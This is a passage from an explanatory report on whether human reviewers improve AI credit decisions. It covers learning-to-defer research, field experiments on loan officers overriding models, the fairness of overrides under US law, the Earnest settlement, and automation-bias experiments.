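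If all errors cost the same, the ideal rule is to refer a case to a human reviewer when the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. Suppose a credit model judges 60% of restaurants correctly and the bank's reviewers judge 55% correctly. For haulage firms, the model is right 85% of the time and the reviewers 90%. The bank should refer the haulage firms, even though the model is less sure about the restaurants.

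Some errors cost lenders more than others, and reviewers have limited time. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. They used a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. In their central scenarios, missing a fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as turning away an honest customer. Their system estimated how likely each of nine analysts was to be right about each alert, then assigned each batch of alerts together, within each analyst's capacity. They report that this cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

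The nine analysts were also synthetic, with errors generated by a formula, so the result is weak evidence of how predictable real analysts' mistakes are. Alves and colleagues also warn that some deferral methods let the model specialise in the cases it will keep. If the reviewers are off sick, the model has to decide the cases it is worst at.

Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who wrongly flagged about 17% of healthy cases in the early morning and 28% by late morning. If the false veto rate rose in the same proportion, the gain in the loan example would fall from $394,500 to about $301,000. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and refers fewer cases when the expert seems to be tiring. In tests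 with simulated experts, it beat ordinary deferral on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. A lender would find it hard to copy because loans go bad too slowly to show whether recent decisions were right.

The cost of a review also depends on how many other cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a 2026 paper, accounts for this by treating human review as a queue. A doubtful loan may be worth an analyst's attention when few cases are waiting, but might not be at the end of the quarter, when reviewing it would delay forty others.

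Learning to defer gives the expert the whole decision, so unlike a veto it also lets the expert approve good applicants whom the model would have refused. But it can still waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the model's data leave two outcomes equally likely, and a fact that only the expert can obtain would determine which is correct. Deferring to the expert loses the information in the model's data. Asking the expert for the fact and adding it to the model's data gives the right answer every time. This supports the earlier suggestion that relationship managers should supply their impressions as data.

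Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reversed the arrangement by having people decide every case and an algorithm choose when to advise them. The 1,096 online participants estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Those who got advice only when it seemed likely to help were slightly more accurate than those who always got it. They also accepted 74% of the advice, compared with 31% for those who always got it.

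They also raised fewer false alarms (23% against 38%) but missed more of the defendants who broke the terms (51% against 42%). That trade would be worthwhile at the costs in the loan example, but not if a bad loan cost more than about 50 times the profit on a good one. The accuracy scores would be the same in both cases.

### Losses and benefits outside the formula

The formula counts only the loans that reviewers stop, so it leaves out deterrence. In a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, but the prospect of being challenged kept the proposers honest. If bankers stop submitting weak applications because a committee will read them, the committee may find almost nothing to veto and look useless. The bank would see the committee's value only after abolishing it, when the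 share of bad loans rose again.

The prospect of an embarrassing veto doesn't change a scoring model's output, so any deterrence has to work on people, such as the bankers who enter the data and the team that sets the cut-off. But bankers could also check less carefully because the committee will check again.

An average loss can also hide a rare, very large one. Suppose one of the 30 bad loans would lose $1.5 million instead of $45,000. A 40% chance of catching it adds $582,000 to the expected value of the veto, more than everything else the reviewers achieve. In most years no such loan would turn up, so the bank's records would not show this benefit. A loss big enough to threaten the bank's survival is also worse than the same amount spread over many small loans, so a bank may reasonably pay to review its largest exposures even when the formula puts the cost above the benefit.

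The formula also counts only the bank's lost profit from a wrongful refusal, $3,000 in the example, although the refused business may lose much more. If the bank added $10,000 for the harm to each good applicant it turned away, the original veto would go from a gain of $394,500 to a loss of $90,500. Some applicants are better off without a loan they could not repay, which counts in the veto's favour. Where the bank has a legal duty to a customer, such as a duty not to discriminate, it can't use the profit from other vetoes to offset a breach.

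## What happened when lenders let staff overrule the model?

To use the break-even ratio, a bank needs to know how often its reviewers stop bad loans and how often they stop good ones. No field study seems to have measured this for a credit committee with a veto over AI advice. The nearest evidence comes from five studies, four of lending and one of investment advice. Most of the people studied were individual officers who could change the model's recommendation in either direction, which is far more power than a veto gives.

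### Human underwriters against an automated one

An American car-finance company compared experienced underwriters with a model, each working alone, so staff could not overrule the software. The company bids against other lenders for loans from car dealers. At the end of 2012 it introduced automated underwriting and began sending each application at random to the software or a human underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

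*Human vs. Machine* (2020), an earlier draft, reports that the experiment covered about 140,000 loans from more than 4,000 dealerships, mostly to people with poor credit. Of the loans that people underwrote, 23.5% defaulted, so a 6.8% reduction means 1.6 percentage points. The human underwriters also charged interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points lower on average.

Part of the explanation is that underwriters earned a monthly commission, and a low bid is more likely to win the loan. The company also restricted risky borrowers' loans above 125% of the car's value, and human-underwritten loans clustered at that limit. Near the limit, these loans were 40.2% more likely than software-underwritten ones to default within three years.

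People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the software's lead in profit grew to 20.8% for borrowers who combined a low credit score, heavy debts and a past bankruptcy. This counts against the claim, often made by defenders of human underwriting, that people are better at judging such complicated cases. Liu (2020) offers a likely reason, based on a small-business lender where all the information the loan officers recorded was available for study. A machine learning model used that information much better than the officers did, mainly because they paid attention to too little of it and overreacted to striking figures in the accounts.

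The car-loan experiment has two limits as evidence about vetoes. Jansen and colleagues saw only the loans the company bought, so they could not tell how many good applicants the underwriters or the software rejected. And the underwriters never saw the software's decisions, so they could not pick out its mistakes.

### Adding human discretion to a score

In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta tested what happens when people can adjust a model's output. They worked with Credit2B, a platform for suppliers that sell goods to other businesses on credit. A neural network predicts which customers will pay late, and the platform turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line. The researchers added a slider that let a supplier move the credit line up or down to reflect its "expertise and private information". They gave the slider to a random half of 428 suppliers, which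 together had nearly 500,000 customers.

Suppliers without the slider could still lend more or less than the platform recommended. Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendation by 18% more than those without it. The experiment therefore compared two levels of discretion and cannot measure how the model would have performed without human involvement.

The suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid more promptly and had better credit scores. The payments are the stronger evidence, because the later scores are also a model's output. All the improvement in credit risk came from private firms that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The extra discretion made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private firms on social media.

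Discretion increased credit risk where several suppliers competed for the same customer. But those suppliers also won more orders afterwards, so they may have accepted slower payment to keep the business. A model trained only to predict late payment doesn't account for that benefit. The experiment was short, and trade credit usually carries no explicit interest and falls due quickly, so the results may not apply to a five-year bank loan. Costello served on the platform's advisory board.

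At a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province, officers made the loan decisions until 2020, and from 2021 an AI system made them alone. In mid-2023 the company brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more, and competition was pushing it towards less familiar borrowers. The AI system now examines more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer reads its report, interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

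Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The company assigned applications to officers at random, but it left no group of loans to the AI alone, so the researchers had to estimate what the AI's terms would have earned. They put the average profit per loan at 13,153 yuan under the officers, 8.6% more than the 12,109 yuan under the AI. The gain averaged only 0.2% of the amount lent, and the officers' changes reduced profit on 43% of the loans.

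The estimate probably overstates the officers' advantage. In the paper's worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, the officer allowed 200,000 yuan at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the AI's limit and repaid just as reliably. On that assumption, the officer's terms earned 5,933 yuan and the AI's would have earned 3,491, but the AI's would have earned more per yuan lent (7.0% against 5.9%). The officer's profit was larger because the loan was twice as large, which is an advantage only if the company had no similarly profitable use for the other 50,000 yuan.

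Across the whole sample, the officers' gains came mainly from differences in loan size. For loans that the AI would have refused, the researchers assume that the company lends the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, and that this person repays as the actual borrower did. The comparison therefore leaves out any benefit from the AI avoiding people who pay late. The company also rarely loses its principal, partly because China has no personal bankruptcy and debt collectors may put pressure on a borrower's relatives. A lender that loses half its money on a default could lose more than it earned by being equally generous.

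### Deciding first, then seeing the advice

Two other research teams had people make a decision before seeing the machine's. In one of these studies, a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), loan evaluators first judged each application on their own, then received an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. Some evaluators had limited information and others had more, and some in each group also saw the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

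In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu said the algorithm was highly accurate and following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small number of corrections, and disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. Evaluators who disagreed were most likely to be right when the algorithm's reasons conflicted, as they might if it counted an applicant's steady income as a strength and frequent changes of employer as a weakness. The article says officers were "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI, but the experiment varied what they could see and did not test an instruction to be sceptical.

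According to Lu's research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made the combination of person and algorithm more valuable when the evaluators had rich information, and less valuable when they had little. A plausible explanation is that evaluators with little information have little to check the reasons against.

W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) describes a related experiment in which Lu and Zhang worked with a Chinese microlender and measured results by default rates. Evaluators could not improve on the machine when they had only more information or only its explanations. With both, they significantly reduced defaults compared with the machine alone. These results are less encouraging than those of the study with Wang, where people helped under all four conditions. The benefit of human review seems to depend a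 good deal on the details, even in similar kinds of lending.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Germany, where a large savings bank was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The researchers asked 27 of the bank's bankers to recommend for or against investing in ten loans each, drawn from 24 old loans with known outcomes. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and had no other information. Each banker made a recommendation alone, then saw the AI's risk rating and made a final one. The researchers paid €10 for a correct answer on one initial and one final recommendation, chosen at random.

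The final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases. The bankers were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. With so few bankers and loans, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy, and it provides no evidence that the bankers improved the advice.

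The bankers' involvement did change how customers behaved. In the second stage, 130 customers decided whether to invest in ten of the loans, before and after receiving advice. On the loans where the AI alone and the banker working with the AI gave identical advice, customers followed it 68% of the time when they believed it came from AI alone, and 79% when they believed a banker had worked with the AI. Across all ten loans, with statistical controls, the difference was 15.5 percentage points, and it was larger for risky loans. Customers who were told only about the banker were about as willing to follow the advice as those told about both.

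Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by 45%. They calculated this from the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to avoiding a total loss, so the average gain in euros was probably smaller. Customers gained because the advice was right on seven of the ten loans. The researchers warn that the same trust would have cost customers money if the advice had been mostly wrong. A bank that puts a human name on AI advice should therefore expect people to trust that advice more, whether or not the human has improved it.

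### Why the results differ

The five studies put people in quite different positions.

| Study | Could staff overrule the model? | What they knew beyond its data | When they saw its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | No, each worked alone | Occasional remarks from car dealers | Never |
| Costello and colleagues | Yes, by adjusting credit lines | Whatever a supplier knew about its customer | Before adjusting |
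| Chen and colleagues | Yes, on every term of the loan | A half-hour interview | Before the interview |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Limited or rich files, depending on the group | After deciding alone |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Nothing about the loans | After deciding alone |

Whether staff had extra information explains much of the pattern. The German bankers had none and did not beat the AI. The suppliers with the slider did better only with customers who had little information on the public record. Chen and colleagues read the notes written by officers at the Zhejiang lender to find out what the officers had learned in the interviews. Officers added more value when they recorded that a borrower's family would help to repay, or explained a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash. One officer wrote that a borrower's debts had recently risen to pay for renovating the family home, which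 was now finished. These effects were small, between 0.2% and 0.5% of the amount lent.

This also helps to explain why the results for car loans and trade credit differ. A car buyer with a bankruptcy, a low score and heavy debts is a complicated case, but most of the complications are on record, and models are good at combining many recorded facts. A family firm with no public accounts may be a simple business, but the facts that matter are not on record. People seem to add value in cases like the family firm, and a bank that sends every "difficult" loan to its committee will mix those cases with ones like the car buyer's.

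The Zhejiang results fit this distinction. Officers did worst against the AI when the borrower already had loans from other institutions, which reduced their contribution by about 1.5% of the amount lent, the largest effect in the study. Chen and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, because officers should have known the AI was better at such cases. They give the same explanation for requests for documents that the AI had already processed. Both findings could have simpler explanations, since a borrower with several debts is harder to assess and a careful officer may want to see the original accounts.

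People do not always use private information well. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, from the journal *Management Science*, summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people predicted demand for products. The participants tended to average their own estimate with the algorithm's, using the same weights each time. A banker who always moved halfway towards the model would move too far after learning that the borrower's main customer was bankrupt, and not far enough when they knew nothing the model lacked. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could then see whether their own information was new.

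Lenders may also get less soft information as applicants start to use AI. In an experiment described in Lu's summary, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. When language models helped write 15% to 30% of the applications, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and defaults did not change. When the share reached 60% to 75%, the applications sounded so alike that evaluators put in less effort and rejected more good borrowers, without avoiding more bad ones.

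Incentives mattered at least as much as information. When officers in Zhejiang came from the same province as the borrower, their contribution was lower by about 1% of the amount lent, presumably because they were more lenient. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans that day than their colleagues typically had. The company encouraged officers to compete by showing everyone's progress on a large screen in real time.

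In July 2024 the company began to judge officers equally on how many loans they approved and how many of those defaulted. Officers then made better use of some kinds of soft information, and the effects of shared origins and distant branches shrank. But algorithm aversion appeared to do more harm than before, and officers did noticeably worse at peak hours and around holidays. The company changed the rules for everyone at once and separated lending from sales at around the same time, so it is hard to tell which change had which effect.

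The order in which people see the advice could also matter, but none of these studies assigned it at random. Wang's evaluators and the German bankers all decided first, and the Zhejiang officers all saw the AI's report first. Better evidence comes from an unfinished paper, described in Lu's summary, about purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology firm. Buyers worked harder when only their managers saw the AI's recommendations. When the buyers saw the recommendations themselves, they relied on them too much, and costs rose. The equivalent at a bank would be to show the score to the committee but not to the banker who prepares the case, though nobody seems to have tried this with loans.

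### Gains from saying yes

Much of the benefit in these studies came from powers that a veto does not include. The AI in Zhejiang had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample, but the officers approved them. They also lent larger sums than the AI recommended. According to the company, the officers rarely refused a loan that the AI had approved.

The other positive results show a similar pattern. Suppliers with the slider made both increases and cuts, but the increases were much larger on average. Costello and colleagues think discretion may be particularly useful for spotting customers whom the model underrates. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people improved both approvals and refusals, but Lu emphasises that they rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

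The evidence for letting staff override a model is better than the evidence for letting them veto it. Hardly anyone in these studies relied on vetoes, so the studies don't show that vetoes fail. Berg's estimate for risk managers who refused mortgages is still more relevant to vetoes, even though it didn't involve AI advice.

### A vetoed loan has no repayment record

Vetoes are harder to study than other overrides because a borrower who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay or default. If an officer approves a loan that the model would refuse, the bank eventually learns whether that was the right decision, but it can't learn this when a committee refuses a loan that the model would approve. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because human decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

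A low default rate among approved loans doesn't show that a committee's vetoes are useful. Suppose one bank's model recommends 1,000 loans, of which 30 are bad. Its reviewers are the better ones from the earlier example, who stop 12 of the bad loans and about 48 of the good ones. The bank makes about 940 loans, and 18 go bad. A second bank has a better model, with only 19 bad loans among its 1,000, but its reviewers veto 6% of the loans at random. It also makes 940 loans, and about 18 go bad. The two banks' accounts look the same, even though only the first bank's committee is valuable.

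From its own accounts, either bank can work out only a range for the number of bad loans the model recommended. That number is 18 in 1,000 if none of the 60 vetoed loans was bad, and 78 if all of them were. In the first case the committee blocked only good loans, and in the second it prevented most of the losses.

The Zhejiang study covers only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the AI and the officers both refused the missing applications. That is reasonable for their question if officers really do approve nearly everything the AI approves. But the few applications that the AI approved and officers refused are the ones needed to study vetoes, and they are missing from the data.

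Researchers can avoid the problem by using old loans with known outcomes, as Yang and colleagues did. They can then check every refusal against the loan's actual outcome. But the reviewers can't interview the borrower or ask a colleague about the firm, so they lack the soft information that is supposed to justify a veto. A bank could use this method to test whether reviewers notice a misread debt figure, but not whether they know their clients.

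Another method compares strict officers with lenient ones. Suppose a bank assigns recommended loans to its officers at random. For every 1,000 loans, the lenient officers veto 20 and let 27 bad ones through, while the strict officers veto 80 and let 18 through. The strict officers' 60 extra vetoes remove 9 more bad loans, a rate of 15%, which is above the 6.25% needed to break even in the earlier example. With 1,000 loans per group, chance could easily produce a gap of nine, so the bank would need many more loans. The comparison also assumes that both groups are equally good at telling good loans from bad ones and differ only in how risky a loan must look before they veto it.

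The most reliable way to test the vetoes is to make a few of the vetoed loans anyway. A bank with 10,000 recommended loans a year and the same reviewers would veto about 600, and could fund 60 of those at random. If the vetoes are as good as in the example, about 12 of the 60 will go bad and the test will cost roughly $396,000, a tenth of what the vetoes gain the bank in a year. If they are no better than chance, only about 2 will go bad and the bank will make about $84,000 on the test. A difference that large would help the bank judge whether the vetoes work. The bank would have to leave out any loan that a reviewer stopped for a legal reason or that the borrower plainly could not afford.

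This only works for small loans. No credit committee will lend the packaging company $5 million to find out whether refusing it was a mistake, and a committee that vetoes six loans a year would need a decade to collect 60 cases. The committee can at least keep a list of the companies it refused and check later which went bankrupt, but that record is hard to interpret because a company may have failed for lack of the loan.

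## Do human overrides make lending fairer?

Overrides can raise a lender's profit and still be unfair if officers make exceptions more readily for some groups of applicants than for others. Yet people often defend human review as a protection against discrimination, arguing that if the software marks women down, a person will notice and correct it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested this claim on people who hire and lend for a living.

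### A fair AI, a discriminatory AI and 1,411 professionals

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. Each simulated work by adding up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also simulated borrowing by deciding how much, if any, to send back from a loan of 100 points (worth €4.30) that had grown to 300. On average, they sent back 108 points.

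The researchers trained AI models on these results to predict who would perform well. A "generic" version used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality. This is a limited kind of fairness, because income or education can still differ between men and women.

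In the summer of 2023, 706 human resources staff and 705 bankers each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. About a third chose without AI grades, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. They also paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

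Regressions in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) imply that people who chose alone picked a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. German professionals picked an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals were evenly split. Analyzed separately, the bankers showed no significant bias by gender or nationality, so most of this evidence of bias comes from the human resources staff.

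With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared, but German professionals still tended to pass over Italians. With the generic AI, professionals chose Italians less often than when they decided alone. Even the Italian professionals moved in that direction. The conference paper reports that the generic AI turned the bias against men into one against women. The full report is less clear. It describes a reduced bias against men overall and finds the reversal among male professionals.

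These shifts occurred even though the professionals did not follow the AI blindly, so a discriminatory model can influence people who ignore most of its advice. When the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one and did not rate it as fairer, although the researchers had explained the difference.

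Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit preferences they had stated before making any choices. These preferences affected choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so the fair AI did not restrain them. It also did not increase their effect, as some researchers had feared neutral advice would by giving prejudiced people a more accurate baseline from which to discriminate.

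The professional bankers also earned less by overriding the AI. Those with the generic AI got back an average of 110 points per loan and would have got 120 by following every recommendation. Those with the fair AI got 107 and would have got 115. Bankers without AI advice got 109, no better than choosing at random. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

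On these figures, the discriminatory AI was the more profitable one to follow. A bank that rewards its reviewers only for profit would encourage them to accept that AI's advice. The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

In the experiment, participants chose between two strangers on a screen, with a few euros at stake, whereas a bank officer normally approves or refuses one applicant at a time and may eventually learn how the loan turned out. The biases could easily be larger or smaller in a real bank. But the experiment undermines the assumption that experienced staff will correct a discriminatory model when they are told it discriminates.

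### Equal scores, unequal approvals

Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants are identical in every way that affects repayment. A fair model recommends approving 700 applicants in each group and rejecting 300. Loan officers can override either recommendation, and they decide doubtful cases in the applicant's favor slightly more often for Group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the model | 700 | 700 |
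| Vetoed by officers | 21 (3%) | 56 (8%) |
| Refused by the model but approved by officers | 45 (15%) | 15 (5%) |
| Final approvals | 724 | 659 |

The officers changed fewer than 7% of the model's decisions, but they created a gap of 6.5 percentage points between the approval rates of two equally creditworthy groups. If the bank tested only the model for bias, it would find none, because the model approved exactly 70% of each group. If the bank allowed officers only to veto approvals, the gap would shrink to 3.5 points, because they could no longer reverse more rejections in one group than in the other.

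A veto is a poor remedy when the model is unfair. Suppose the model recommends 700 loans in Group A but only 600 in the equally creditworthy Group B. A committee that can only refuse loans would have to turn down 100 people in Group A to equalise the numbers. Helping the 100 people wrongly refused in Group B requires low-side overrides, which approve applicants the model rejected. These are also the decisions that an officer's sympathy for some applicants can influence most.

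Bias in overrides often works through small acts of help. Two applicants might both score 612 when the cut-off is 620. The officer went to school with one of them, asks whether they have any other income, and learns of a second job. The other applicant also has a second job, but the officer doesn't ask. The officer may have meant no harm and may even have a sound reason on file for approving the first applicant.

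### What American examiners compare

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, in which a lender treats similar applicants differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms one group. If the officer's willingness to help the two applicants with 612 points depended on their race, the refusal is disparate treatment.

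A single pair of files rarely proves much, so examiners need to see the pattern. The *Examination Handbook* (2007) of the now-defunct Office of Thrift Supervision contained a version of the procedures that American bank supervisors share. It told examiners to request the number of high-side and low-side overrides of each type, along with any guidance employees had received on their power to override. With the files behind those numbers, an examiner can look for a rejected applicant from one group who scored at least as well as an applicant from another group who was approved through an override, and then ask the bank to explain the difference.

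Supervisors don't forbid discretion. An article from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, says that how much discretion is too much depends on the bank. It advises banks to find out where their staff have discretion before deciding how to limit the risk. That review should include pricing, since an override can change an interest rate or a fee as well as an approval.

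Federal fair-lending policy has changed a good deal since 2025, mostly on disparate impact. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop examining for disparate impact and removed references to it from their fair-lending handbook, according to the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025). National Mortgage News' *OCC rolls back disparate impact oversight* reported that the agency still carries out regular fair-lending risk assessments. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). It is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final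 Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

These changes do not seem to affect comparisons of overrides for similar applicants, because those comparisons look for disparate treatment. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) already had separate headings for disparate treatment in how lenders apply credit scores and disparate impact from the scoring algorithm.

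A bank might have an override rule that approves anyone within ten points of the cut-off who has been a customer for ten years. If officers apply the rule to everyone, but most long-standing customers belong to one group, an OCC examiner would no longer pursue the resulting gap. The bank still has a disparate-treatment problem if officers waive the ten-year requirement for only some applicants. State authorities can also apply their own laws, as Massachusetts did with a student lender.

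### Earnest and its underwriters

In July 2025 Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case about its lending, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The announcement emphasised AI, but the settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, devotes nearly as much space to the people who could overrule the AI. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

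Earnest's models produced a score used to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. Officially, only a senior credit officer or a credit committee could approve an exception, but the Attorney General alleges that ordinary underwriters could override the models on both approval and price until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to weigh them, and Earnest had no practice for recording exceptions. An underwriter could offer a discount to somebody with a job at a top law firm, even if the score indicated a higher rate.

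Some applicants in similar financial circumstances therefore got different results. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments, when a single adjustment could push an application across the approval threshold. But the settlement does not give override rates by race, so it doesn't show that the overrides favoured a particular group. Its specific claim about race concerns the model, which used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The Attorney General alleges that this input made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Earnest stopped using it in the refinancing model in September 2017.

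Human discretion also shaped the software. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest built its refinancing model on variables that staff had selected at their discretion, without firm procedures for checking whether they predicted default. It then designed the model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate the earlier lending decisions. If that is right, ending underwriters' overrides would not have removed their influence, because a model trained on past approvals can reproduce the underwriters' preferences even after they leave.

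The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for fair lending every year. Earnest must also train any underwriters who use judgement, review their decisions annually and put controls on overrides of scores and prices. It must document each of those decisions and keep the record for at least four years. The settlement also deals with inaccurate refusal notices, which a later section covers under the duty to give reasons.

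### Profits at the margin

Even with complete records, unequal override rates are hard to interpret. The officers in the invented example may have vetoed more of Group B out of prejudice, but in a real bank they might also have had relevant information about those borrowers that the model lacked. The economist Gary Becker proposed a way to tell the difference, called the outcome test. If a lender holds every group to the same standard, the applicants it only just approves should be equally profitable across groups. If barely approved immigrants are more profitable than barely approved natives, the lender must have set a higher bar for immigrants.

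The test has to use these marginal applicants because averages can be misleading. If a bank refuses everyone with a default risk above 10%, most approved borrowers might have a risk of 2% in one group and 8% in another. The groups' average default rates would differ widely even though the bank applied the same rule to both.

Researchers can find the marginal applicants by comparing strict and lenient officers, the same method that can show whether vetoes work. Suppose a lender assigns applicants to officers at random, and for every 1,000 native-born applicants a lenient officer approves 100 more than a strict one. If those extra loans add £20,000 in profit, the lender earns an average of £200 on each marginal native-born applicant. If 100 extra loans to immigrants add £70,000, it earns an average of £700 on each marginal immigrant, and it has been rejecting profitable applicants.

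*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom. The lender assigned each first-time applicant to an examiner of the same nationality by blind rotation, so chance largely determined who got a strict examiner. Examiners could accept or refuse the loan but could not change its size or price. They decided on the spot, using standard credit information and a brief contact with the applicant.

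Marginal immigrant applicants brought in £566 more long-term profit than marginal native-born ones, nearly four times as much. Marginal older applicants brought in £348 more than younger ones. The researchers found no significant difference between women and men.

The evidence suggests that this bias came from the lender evaluating its examiners on short-run defaults, rather than from prejudice. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other applicants with the same expected long-term profit, so an examiner who wanted a good evaluation had a reason to refuse them. When Dobbie and colleagues repeated the test with short-run defaults instead of long-term profits, the bias disappeared. A bank that scores its reviewers on early defaults could produce the same pattern even if its staff have no prejudice.

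The researchers also simulated a machine learning model that ranked applicants by long-term profit. They estimate that it would have eliminated the bias and earned the lender about 58% more per applicant on the marginal decisions and over 30% more across all applicants. They calculated this from past loans, and the examiners had no AI advice to override. Still, the result suggests that the goal a lender sets for its staff or software can matter more to fairness than whether a person makes the final decision.

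A lender can pass the outcome test and still break the law. If examiners correctly judged that one ethnic group repaid less often and used ethnicity to decide, their marginal profits could be equal across groups, but such discrimination is illegal in Britain and the United States. The test also needs thousands of decisions by officers who differ in strictness. A bank with a single credit committee has no other decision-makers to compare the committee with, so it would have to match similar applicants and read the committee's written reasons.

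## How often do reviewers accept wrong machine advice, and do committees do better?

A veto saves money only if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong, and the lending studies give little evidence of how often they do. Psychologists and medical researchers have measured this more directly by giving people wrong advice and counting how many followed it. Their results range from about a quarter of cases to two-thirds or more, partly because reviewers had different information to check the advice against and partly because researchers counted differently.

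### Acting on bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A credit committee makes a commission error if it follows the AI paper's recommendation to approve the packaging company's loan, although the accounts in the appendix show that the company can't cover its interest. It makes an omission error if the paper leaves out a breach of the bank's lending limits and nobody asks about one. A veto would stop the loan in both cases, but in the second case the members have no warning that would prompt them to use it.

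The research began in aviation. By the 1990s computers had taken over much of the navigation and fault-finding on airliners. Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and the psychologist Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago wanted to know what crews did when the computers were wrong. Skitka's *Automation*, the final report of a project with NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to stay on course, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched for gauges moving into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges never did.

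The aid did not alert students to 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without one missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the map or gauges. Students followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), and almost a quarter followed all six.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little to make them look for the mistakes. The aid still helped overall, since the students who used it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events and the others to 84.

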